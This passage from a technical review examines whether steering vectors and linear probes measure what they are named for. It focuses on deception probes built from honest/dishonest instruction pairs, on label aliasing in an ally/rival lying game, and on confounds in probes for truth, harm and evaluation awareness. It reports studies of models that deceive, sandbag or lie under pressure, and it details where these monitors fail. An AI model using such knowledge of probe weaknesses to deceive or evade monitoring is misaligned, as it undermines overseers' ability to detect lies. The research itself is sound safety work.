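which is always below 1. If a random vector affects the logits exactly as much as v does, the ratio is 0.71. The six values that Venkatesh and Kurapath report average 0.70. In the five-trait version, the perpendicular vectors moved the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as v did, so they are clearly not in the null space.

A weaker claim still seems to hold approximately, that two vectors can produce different text with the same amount of formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that this is because v changes the logits coherently, while a random vector scatters its effect over unrelated tokens and so leaves the trait alone. When they repeated the test in four settings, including tweets and refusals, the 24 values of d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. All were above 0.2, the limit they had set for equivalence, and seven were above 0.5.

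Goldman-Wetzler and Turner provide better evidence that very different vectors can steer a model alike. They found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behavior (cited in Nadaf, 2026, *Steerable but Not Decodable*). Because they searched for vectors that reproduced a visible effect, their result doesn't depend on a score that barely changes.

### Why this matters more for reading

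What follows is a derivation from the null-space argument, not something that Venkatesh and Kurapath tested. Steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v, because Jv₀ = 0. But J doesn't appear in the dot product that gives a reading:

h·(v + v₀) = h·v + h·v₀

The last term can be anything. Suppose that activations have three coordinates and the output doesn't depend on the third. Let v = (1, 0, 0) and v₀ = (0, 0, 1), so v and v + v₀ steer identically. Two texts give these scores:

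| Activation | Score under v | Score under v + v₀ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 4) | 3 | 7 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 |

The second text is more malicious if v measures malice, but the first is more malicious if v + v₀ does. No steering experiment could show which vector measures malice.

The harm depends on how much h·v₀ varies between texts. If the third coordinate were 4 for every text, all the scores would rise by 4 and their order would stay the same. If it varied with something irrelevant, such as the topic, it would add noise. If it contained information about the trait that the model had computed by that point but didn't use later, it could even improve the probe.

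Two vectors v and v′ steer alike if J(v − v′) = 0, and they read alike if h·(v − v′) is the same for every text. The first condition depends on what later layers do with an activation, and the second depends on which activations occur. Neither condition implies the other. For example, if the second coordinate affects the output but is always 0 in ordinary text, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) give identical readings but steer differently.

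*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) studies a related technique, in which researchers copy part of one activation into another. It distinguishes "disconnected" directions, which correlate with a feature but don't affect the output, from "dormant" directions, which normally stay almost constant but can change the output if pushed far enough.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses the same vector, v, to steer a model and as one measure of the trait. It steers the model at layer 20 during games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and takes the dot product of layer 20 activations with v as a trait score. If the activations are read after v is added at strength β, the score rises by β(v·v) whatever the model goes on to do. The study also uses the players' choices and a judge model's ratings, which don't have this problem.

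### The best probe and the best steering vector

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested the difference directly in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. It covered truthfulness, using true and false answers to questions, and sentiment, using positive and negative reviews.

They compared a whole family of directions,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, the same subtraction that gives a trait vector. Σ records how much activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points the same way as Δμ. When λ is smaller, w gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons.

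Suppose the two groups differ by 2 on average in each of two coordinates. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a standard deviation of 5 and also depends on the topic. The mean difference is (2, 2). Dividing each coordinate by its variance gives (2, 0.08), which puts almost no weight on the noisy coordinate. AUROC, a common measure for comparing probes, is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the mean difference has an AUROC of about 0.71 and the adjusted direction has one of about 0.93.

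The noise doesn't affect steering, because steering adds the same vector for every text. So although the adjusted direction is the better probe, it is only about 74% as effective for steering as the mean difference at the same length, if both coordinates affect the output equally.

Sadeghi and Becker found much the same in real models. To compare the vectors fairly, they scaled each one so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

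| | Best probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Steering for truthfulness | 21% to 64% | 100% |
| Steering for sentiment | 99% to 111% | 100% |

The steering figures are relative to the mean difference. Across ten layers in each model, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best for reading in 59 of 60 cases. The practical gap was smaller for sentiment, where the best probe also steered well.

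The AUROC of 0.60 is the most worrying number here for trait vectors. It means that a mean difference can steer a model well and still rank a false answer above a true one 40% of the time. The figures for "evil" could be better or worse, because truthfulness and sentiment aren't character traits, and because Sadeghi and Becker read only the last token of each text, whereas the usual method for persona vectors averages over a whole answer.

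### Failures in both directions

Other studies have found directions that can be used to detect a property but don't reliably steer the model. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that a linear probe could tell correct from incorrect reasoning on arithmetic puzzles, but steering along the directions brought no consistent improvement. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a direction that recovered a true-or-false bit perfectly had no effect at small steering strengths in some tests.

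Nadaf more often found the opposite pattern, in which steering worked but a direct readout of the answer failed. He made vectors for 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, by subtracting activations without worked examples from activations with them. He then applied the model's output layer to unsteered activations at each earlier layer to see whether it produced the right answer. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although this method failed at every layer. A small nonlinear classifier recovered the answer in five of those ten. In only three combinations was the answer readable when steering failed. This is indirect evidence about trait probes, because Nadaf was looking for the answer to a task, not scoring texts with the steering vector itself.

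A successful steering test therefore doesn't show that a vector v measures the trait. It can show that steering along v changes the trait, if researchers compare the result with both no steering and several random directions. They need the unsteered baseline because random directions may have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction shifted the behavior under study by 7 to 8 percentage points at the higher strengths. To validate v for monitoring, researchers have to compute h·v on new texts whose labels they trust and check whether the scores rank the texts correctly. Even if they do, the labels may fit more than one trait, so v may be measuring a different one.

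## How much does the instruction pair decide what a deception probe detects?

Deception is the trait for which researchers have varied the wording most widely and then tested the resulting probes on labeled answers. The usual deception probe starts from an instruction pair, two instructions that differ in little more than whether they ask for honesty. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced this probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), adapting instructions and data from Zou and colleagues.

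### How the probe works

The default honest instruction is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The paired instruction replaces "honest" with "dishonest" or "deceptive". The researchers write the model's answer themselves, using the same simple factual sentence after both instructions, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal". They record the activations at each token of the sentence except the last five, then train a logistic regression (a standard way to fit a linear probe) to predict which instruction preceded the sentence.

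Without the last five tokens, the recording stops at around "The blue whale is the", before the sentence becomes true or false. The words are the same under both instructions, so the probe can use only the instruction's effect on the activations. This training doesn't require any deception, because the model doesn't choose the words and a sentence labeled "dishonest" may be true.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* that the 2025 probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests where a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. But it also raised false alarms, and later work found that it often flagged harmless fiction and role-play. This may be because it had learned to distinguish reciting facts from more inventive tasks.

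### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues wanted to know which choices in this recipe matter most. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, varying the instruction pair, the training facts, the layer and the tokens. They scored each probe on 150 answers, with 25 honest and 25 deceptive ones from each of three test sets. An analysis of variance then divided the differences in AUROC among the four choices:

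| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Training facts | 2.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% |
| Everything else | 23.6% |

These figures are good evidence that the wording of the instruction pair can determine whether a probe works. They don't measure how important each choice is in general, because a factor's share of the variance depends on how widely the researchers varied it. Suppose four instruction pairs have average AUROCs of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, a variance of 0.0125. Two layers shift the result by 0.02 up or down, a variance of 0.0004, and noise adds a variance of 0.004. The instruction pair then explains 74% of the total variance and the layer 2%. If we instead choose two layers that shift the result by 0.1 up or down, the layer explains 38% and the pair only 47%, though the pairs' average AUROCs haven't changed. If we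 keep the original layers but drop the best and worst pairs, the pair's share falls to 36%.

The team tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42, all between the middle of the model and about three-quarters of the way through. A probe's performance can vary greatly over a wider range. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-pair probes at layers 20 and 40 of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model with 80 layers. From layer 20 to layer 40, the AUROC rose from 0.109 to 0.936 on lies in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, but fell from 0.93 to 0.338 on lies about insider trading.

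Averages hide much of this. Over five sets of lies, the mean AUROC rose only from 0.697 to 0.778, because losses on some kinds of lie partly offset gains on others. An analysis of variance on pooled or averaged scores could therefore attribute little of the variance to the layer, even if the choice of layer decided which lies the probe caught.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar reversal in probes for true statements. They trained probes in Llama 3.1 8B on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". Probes from layers 4 to 10 of 32 almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones, while probes from the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated sentences. Instructing the model to judge whether each statement was correct also changed the probes' directions.

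A large share of variance also doesn't mean that better wording would help much. The default pair already has an AUROC of 0.984 on Convincing Game, one of the three sets behind the analysis, so other pairs could differ from it there almost only by doing worse. If the pool included the control pairs described below, which aren't about deception, they would probably have raised the share further.

Natarajan and colleagues also conclude that instruction-pair probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content, since changing the training facts made so little difference. But the design nearly guarantees that result, because the same facts follow both instructions and so can't help predict the label. The choice of facts would matter just as little if the probe had learned to detect play-acting or a readiness to make things up.

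### Meaning or phrasing?

The 70.6% could come from differences in what the pairs ask for or in how they word the same request. Natarajan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs that differ in each of these ways.

Twenty-three pairs follow a taxonomy of deception from a 1991 book edited by Druckman and Bjork. Sixteen each target a kind of deception, such as a white lie, a bluff, concealment or a hoax. The other seven are controls for behavior that isn't deceptive, such as joking or protecting someone's privacy. The white-lie pair contrasts answering plainly with telling a pleasant untruth to spare someone's feelings. The concealment pair contrasts being open about the basis for a claim with hiding it or leaving out relevant context.

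Another 34 pairs, including the default, vary the framing without targeting a particular kind of deception. One pair is "Be honest in your responses" and "Be dishonest in your responses". Another repeats "Be honest" seven times, and several are a full paragraph long.

The framings also differ in meaning, though. Some ask for "inaccurate information", which an honest but misinformed assistant could also provide. One dishonest prompt describes a fact-checker whose job is to falsify statements, and another asks for an assistant that confuses its users. Differences among the 34 would therefore reflect meaning as well as phrasing.

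Natarajan and colleagues print all the pairs in their appendix but give no separate variance share for the framings. The closest evidence is the score of their best single probe, which they chose without using the taxonomy pairs. Its mean AUROC over ten test sets was 0.721, compared with 0.689 for the default pair, so reframing helped a little on average. But we can't tell from this how badly the worst framings did, and the framings' contribution to the 70.6% depends on the spread between good and bad ones.

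A comparison of two published probes also suggests that the instruction's wording matters. Zou and colleagues' dishonest instruction uses the word "untruthful", and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues replaced it with "dishonest" while keeping nearly the same training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested both probes on Llama 3.3 70B as it played 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. When they put true and false answers after the same character prompt, the "untruthful" probe had an AUROC of 0.824 and the "dishonest" probe had an AUROC of 0.438.

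The probes differed in fitting method and in how the layer was chosen, as well as in the word, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the word contributed. Natarajan and colleagues could get closer to an answer with their existing probes by checking whether "Be honest" once and "Be honest" seven times give similar scores. So far, their 70.6% shows that the instruction pair matters a great deal, but not whether its meaning matters.

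### What the targeted pairs add

The evidence that an instruction pair's meaning matters comes mainly from the taxonomy pairs. The ten test sets contain Gemma's own answers. Five come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state as true. The others include fictional scenarios, direct instructions to lie and deliberate underperformance.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | How the researchers chose it |
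|---|---|---|
| Default pair | 0.689 | In advance |
| Best single pair outside the taxonomy | 0.721 | On 150 separate answers |
| Best taxonomy pair for each set | 0.797 | After scoring every pair on that set |

For every set, at least one taxonomy pair beat the default. But the last row, unlike the other two, uses the best of 23 probes, chosen after seeing the results. Someone monitoring a model doesn't know which probe will be best on the next batch of answers, and choosing afterwards also rewards luck.

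The smallest set, AI Liar, has 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers, so an AUROC of 0.7 on it has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors, the best one's AUROC would come out about 0.13 too high. The errors aren't independent, because all the probes score the same answers, and with a correlation of 0.8 the inflation would be about 0.06. It should be smaller on the larger sets, so luck probably explains some but not all of the average gain of 0.108.

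The table compares a different taxonomy pair for each set with one general pair for all ten. A fairer test of meaning would also pick the best of 34 framings for each set afterwards, which would raise the scores in the general pair's row, possibly by a lot.

The largest gain was on "MASK known facts", where the model is pressured to lie about something it knows. The default pair had an AUROC of 0.374, and a pair about giving convenient but inaccurate answers reached 0.697. Chance can't explain a rise that large on about 200 answers. But an AUROC of 0.374 means that the default probe scored honest answers above deceptive ones more often than not. Reversing its sign would have given 0.626, so most of the improvement comes from correcting the probe's direction, and only about 0.07 comes from separating the answers better. However, nobody would know to reverse the sign without labeled answers.

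Some of the winning pairs match their test sets in meaning. The pressure pair did best on the set about pressure, and the concealment pair did best on sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do, raising the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657. These matches are encouraging, but with 16 kinds of deception to choose from, it is easy to find a plausible explanation for whichever pair wins. In their February preprint, Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that other features of the prompts could be responsible and suggest test sets built around particular kinds of deception.

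Probes trained on part of a test set and scored on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so Gemma's activations separate honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly in those nine. These probes may not be detecting deception, since a probe trained this way can use any quirk of the set. Even so, probes built from the best-worded instruction pairs detected only part of what a linear probe could find.

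### The Boeing spokesperson

Two wordings can produce opposite results on the same answer. In one example from the MASK set, Gemma tells the truth in a scenario where doing so conflicts with loyalty to Boeing. The default probe flags the answer as deceptive, while the probe from the "overt lie" pair scores it as honest.

Natarajan and colleagues found several such cases, often with the model acting as a spokesperson or public relations representative. They suggest that the default probe responds when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie, while the overt-lie probe responds more to whether the statement is correct. These two properties usually go together, and the scenario pulls them apart:

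| Answer | Contradicts the facts? | Departs from the role? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant tells the truth | No | No |
| Spokesperson tells the truth | No | Yes |
| Spokesperson lies for the company | Yes | No |

A probe that tracks the middle column classifies the spokesperson correctly. A probe that tracks the last column flags the truthful spokesperson but not the lying one, so it would score below chance over enough cases.

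The wording makes this explanation plausible. The instructions in the default pair are to pretend to be a kind of person, which is playing a role. Those in the overt-lie pair are to state either the "ground truth exactly as given" or a contradictory fact, with no mention of what sort of person is speaking.

von Klinski and colleagues provide some independent support. They gave a model simple sums and told it to put the answer in square brackets, and then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. The "dishonest" probe had an AUROC of 0.170 for picking out the correct answer. In other words, it scored the obedient mistake as more honest about 83% of the time. That is what we would expect from a probe that reacts to disobedience, though putting a sum in the wrong brackets is a long way from defying an employer.

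The default probe may not be wrong about the spokesperson, because researchers disagree about what counts as a lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a dataset around the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They count a true statement as the lie, because the user expects falsehoods. By that standard, the truthful spokesperson looks more like a deceiver, at least to whoever wrote the prompt. Someone who wants to protect the public from false statements would prefer the overt-lie probe, while someone looking for models that secretly defy their instructions might prefer the default one.

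The example doesn't show that the meaning of "overt lie" made the difference, because that pair also leaves out the instruction to pretend. One of the 34 framings asks the model to respond "with what is true" or "with what is false", which is nearly the same request in plainer words. If the probe from that framing also did not flag the spokesperson, it would suggest that the contrast between truth and falsity matters here, rather than the particular phrasing.

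### Many kinds of deception, or a few directions?

Natarajan and colleagues advise organizations to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it, because no single pair did best everywhere. But another of their results suggests that the 16 kinds are less distinct than their names. They compared the scores that the 23 taxonomy probes gave to the same answers and grouped the probes whose scores rose and fell together:

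| Probes in the group | Correlations within it |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, pressure | 0.52 to 0.90 |
| Backstab, hoax, pretense | 0.58 to 0.74 |
| Counterfeit | Alone in its group |
| Seven controls | 0.47 to 0.84 |

They take this as a sign that many wordings lead to a small number of shared "deceptive intent" directions. The separate group of controls partly supports this interpretation, because it shows that not every pair of contrasting instructions produces the same probe.

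But the groups don't match the meanings of the words very well. The dishonest forgery and counterfeit prompts are nearly the same, since one tells the model to fabricate details or evidence and the other tells it to make up sources or evidence. Yet forgery groups with white lies and evasion, while counterfeit doesn't group with any other pair. This may be because their honest prompts differ in a way the names don't suggest. The honest forgery prompt is about admitting that you can't verify a claim, and the honest counterfeit prompt is about citing only real sources.

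Because the correlations pool answers from all ten sets, they may also overstate how similarly the probes detect deception. Two probes that both score fictional scenarios high and trivia low will correlate strongly even if they flag different fictional answers as lies. Correlations within each set would be more informative.

Other studies of probes trained on different kinds of lie give some support to the first view, that deception comes in many kinds. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations and tested them on four sets of lies. The best kind of training lie depended on the test set and the layer, and a mixture of all three was never best.

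There is also evidence for a shared direction. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies in English and found that it picked out lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German perfectly. Probes also transferred between role-play and a bluffing game. The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and they told every lie on instruction from researchers. The probes may therefore have detected a trace of the instruction rather than something common to all lies.

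*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to tell with spontaneous lies, which it told because a scenario gave it a reason to. The directions for instructed and spontaneous lies had cosine similarities of about 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above chance. The best probe trained on instructed lies separated honest from deceptive answers in the spontaneous set with 89% balanced accuracy. But when a probe trained on instructed lies also had to classify the type of lie, it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

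Both views can be right, then, and Ying and colleagues make the best case for combining them. They trained probes on five types of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. Each probe worked well on the other four types but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all five types and the sycophantic lies worked well on all of them, so a general direction existed even though training on a single type hadn't found it. They also found directions that worked for only one type.

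A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence for separate kinds of deception, since the wording may have missed what the kinds have in common. Training on a broad mixture of data won't necessarily find the general direction, though. Moustafa and colleagues' probe, trained on a mixture, did poorly on lies unlike those in its training data, while Ying and colleagues' training data covered every type they tested.

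One way to look for a general direction is to use many descriptions at once. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had models play various deceptive and honest characters, and limited their probes to the main directions along which the characters differed. These probes transferred better than ordinary ones. Al Zami and colleagues extended the approach to larger models and added ten roles that either deny knowledge or speak honestly about what they know. In three of four models, a single direction from the larger set of roles beat ordinary probes trained on one set of lies, but it did worse than them in Qwen2.5-72B.

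The extra roles also show that a description written for one kind of lie can produce a probe that detects something else. Al Zami and colleagues used only the new roles, which described people who hide what they know, to build a direction for catching models that falsely claim not to know something. In Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 88% of those lies, but also 95% of the answers in which the model honestly said it didn't know. When they compared only answers with exactly the same words, its AUROC was 0.712, and random directions could reach 0.733. The probe mostly detected models saying "I do not know", whether or not they were lying.

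## When do the training examples fail to settle what a probe measures?

Al Zami and colleagues' "I do not know" probe has a problem statisticians call aliasing. Two possible meanings of its label coincide on every training example, so we can't tell from the data which one the probe learned. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would a perfect score on held-out ones, because the two meanings coincide on those too.

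### An ally and a rival

Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies aliasing in a simple game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an "access flag" set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code (say, L for 0 and K for 1) changes from trial to trial.

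| User | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on ally trials. She could label each trial with the secret bit and call the result a truth probe, or label it with the answer the task calls for and call the result a prescribed-answer probe. The two sets of labels are identical for allies, so training produces the same weights either way.

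On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Here are four such trials with made-up probe scores:

| Trial | Probe score | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

If the label is the secret bit, trials 1 and 2 should outrank trials 3 and 4. Only one of the four possible comparisons comes out right (trial 2 over trial 3), so the AUROC is 0.25. If the label is the prescribed answer, the comparisons are the same but trials 3 and 4 should come out on top. They do so in three of the four, for an AUROC of 0.75. Any comparison that is right under one label is wrong under the other, and a tie counts as half under both, so for any scores whatsoever

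AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

"The truth probe scored 0.25" and "the prescribed-answer probe scored 0.75" therefore describe the same result. The first sounds much more alarming because readers naturally take a below-chance truth score as a sign that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

### Adding the rival trials

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it lied to the rival on every trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, across three training runs. Scored against what the model said instead, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994. A second probe, trained on both ally and rival trials with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still read the truth from them.

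In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the two probes' weights was 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer. It would be −1 if the second probe were the first with its sign reversed, so the second probe isn't simply the reverse of the first.

Aliasing doesn't determine which meaning a probe will track on new data. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In Gemma, too, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials correctly at earlier layers and reversed the ranking only at later ones. So we would expect a low score from a probe that tracks the prescribed answer, but we could not have predicted it from the ally trials alone. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains other below-chance results, such as the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues found on MASK.

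The comparison between the two probes is not entirely fair, because the mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted one had about 350. The two labels would still have been identical with more ally trials, so I doubt that the number of examples alone explains the difference, but Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal numbers. Training the mixed probe also requires labeled lies, which someone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught lying may not have.

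The probe might also be reading a copy of the bit, since the system prompt contains it. In a harder version of the experiment, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, while a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. This makes simple copying unlikely in the harder version, but the model lied to rivals only about 55% of the time there.

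A bit that a probe can read may also play no part in the model's answer. Steering the reward-trained Gemma along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even at high strengths. In a Gemma that lied because of an instruction, steering along the ally-fitted direction could move the share of truthful answers from 16% to 93% on trials where the bit was 1. The mixed direction, which was the better truth probe, moved it only between 37% and 52%.

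### Refitted and frozen probes

The same ambiguity can distort comparisons between prompts. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of an instruction about how Llama 3.1 8B should treat rivals, from a suggestion to consider whether revealing the value is wise to an order to lie without exception. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. One version served as a reference, and the other 14 were test cases for two kinds of ally-fitted probe:

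| Probe | AUROC for the truth on rival trials |
|---|---|
| Refitted for each wording | 0.080 to 1.000 |
| Fitted on the reference wording, then frozen | 0.875 to 1.000 |

The second row gives no evidence that certain wordings make the model conceal the truth, although the first row alone might suggest it. The two probes differed most on a wording for which the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual validation could not have distinguished them.

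Rewording the prompt changes the activations. If the researcher also refits the probe, its weights change too, and the researcher can't tell from the score which change affected it. The model's behavior doesn't explain the differences in score either. Two of the wordings led the model to lie to rivals 80.3% and 80.5% of the time, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Refitting a deception probe at each checkpoint of a training run raises the same problem. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.30, the model may have changed, or the new probe may be measuring the other meaning. Scoring the first probe, unchanged, at every checkpoint helps distinguish these explanations. If its score stays high while the refitted probe's score falls, the information is still readable along the first probe's direction.

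A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu applied a mixed probe from the stated-bit task to the queue task, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. It is therefore best to report both probes' results.

### Different models need different probes

A frozen probe generally can't be used to compare separate models, because the coordinates of one model's activations don't correspond to those of another. Researchers have to build a new probe for each model, usually from one set of prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the choice of prompts matters when probing for "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is taking a test.

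Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then paired them to make 36 contrasts with identical task text. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the awareness score and log model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 contrasts positive and 15 negative. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both of their results are within this range.

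Correlations across four models are often extreme by chance. But the trend for a given contrast was largely the same when Noël recomputed it on separate halves of the test items, and correlations across six sizes of Qwen3 were also positive for some contrasts and negative for others. The choice of model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores, though this figure, like Natarajan and colleagues' 70.6%, depends on how much the wordings varied. Noël estimates, on fairly generous assumptions, that ranking models reliably would require about nine contrasts.

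The experiment is also close to the missing paraphrase test for trait vectors. Two directions from the same contrast but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different contrasts had a cosine similarity of 0.37. The contrasts may differ in meaning as well as phrasing, so a strict paraphrase could change the direction much less.

### Leaving one wording out

An appendix to *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes an easy way to check for this kind of dependence. Jayabahu wrote five pairs of honest and deceptive instructions for the game, trained a probe on four pairs to detect which kind of instruction was present, and tested it on the fifth. In Gemma, the AUROC ranged from 0.404 to 1.000, depending on the layer and the pair left out.

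Four of the pairs contain contrasting words such as "truth" and "falsehood". The other pair avoids them and just specifies which value to report.

| Pair left out | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Layer 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the four with contrasting words | 0.969 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.942 |
| The one without them | 0.404 | 0.501 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.867 |

At the shallow layers, the probe seems to have learned the vocabulary, but by layer 24 it had learned something that carried over to all five wordings. Researchers could run the same check on a trait vector's five pairs of prompts.

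Even a probe that detects every wording of "deceive" may not detect lies. The labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree at a rate of

½[(1 − a) + b]

where a is how often the model lies after an honest instruction and b is how often it lies after a deceptive one. This assumes equal numbers of both instructions and counts only trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% and 68.8% of the time, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of trials. With one pair of instructions, Gemma obeyed every time, so the two labels were the same and no test on those trials could separate them. At 99% agreement, a researcher would need 2,500 trials to expect 25 disagreements.

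Jayabahu used the trials on which Gemma disobeyed to test whether the instruction probes could also detect actual lies. Only two of the five left-out wordings had enough of these trials. At the final layer, one probe had an AUROC of 0.607 and the other 0.080. The probes were tested on different wordings, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but neither score justifies calling the probes lie detectors.

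### Harmful bread and confident mistakes

This objection to probes predates trait vectors. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that early probes for true statements failed on negated sentences, and that Marks and Tegmark suspected the probes were detecting "other features that correlate with truth on their training data". Researchers have since found the same problem in probes for several other properties.

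In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that detect malicious requests and were at least 98% accurate on the usual test data. The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned requests as harmless. When the team paraphrased the cleaned requests, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had relied heavily on the way people phrase harmful requests. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

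The unintended meaning in that case was superficial, but it can also be close to the intended one. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models questions about mathematics and film actors, then asked each model whether its own answer was correct. Models usually endorse their right answers, so Lu compared right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A standard direction, from the average incorrect answer to the average correct one, ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in all eight tests that transferred it from one subject to the other. In these cases, the direction labeled "correct" followed the model's judgment of its own answer.

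Lu kept only cases where the model was confident in its judgement, so these results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

### Polite malice and rude kindness

None of these experiments used a character trait, so applying their results to "evil" is an inference. If every evil example is also rude and every contrasting example is polite, the vector separates evil from good and rude from polite equally well. The experimenter then chooses to call it "evil", just as the experimenter chose "truth" on the ally trials. Sycophancy has a similar problem if the users in the data are always wrong, because agreeing with the user then always means endorsing an error.

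The repair is to add the two missing combinations:

| | Rude | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | Insults a user and sabotages her work | Warmly recommends a ruinous investment |
| **Kind** | Grumbles, swears and fixes the problem | Helps courteously |

Each example can be described by two coordinates, malice and rudeness, each 0 or 1. If all the malicious examples are rude and all the kind ones are polite, subtracting the kind average from the malicious average gives (1, 1), which scores polite malice and rude kindness the same. If all four combinations appear equally often, the malicious examples average (1, 0.5) and the kind ones average (0, 0.5). The difference is then (1, 0), so rudeness no longer affects the score.

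A few counterexamples aren't enough to remove rudeness from this kind of vector. If only a tenth of the malicious examples are polite and a tenth of the kind ones are rude, the averages are (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1), and the vector is (1, 0.8). Logistic regression can make better use of rare counterexamples because it is trained to classify individual examples correctly, rather than just subtracting averages.

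The judge model could also undo the repair. If it misses the malice in courteous answers, the usual filter will remove the examples the researcher added.

Another option is to hold the style fixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts different descriptions into the same sentence, matches their lengths, and builds separate contrasts for style, such as formal against casual. This keeps tone mostly out of the persona contrast, but it can't separate meanings within a description. One description is of a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and its opposite is of a writer who is cautious and helpful, so recklessness and harm still vary together. Adding a writer who is cautious but harmful would help separate the two.

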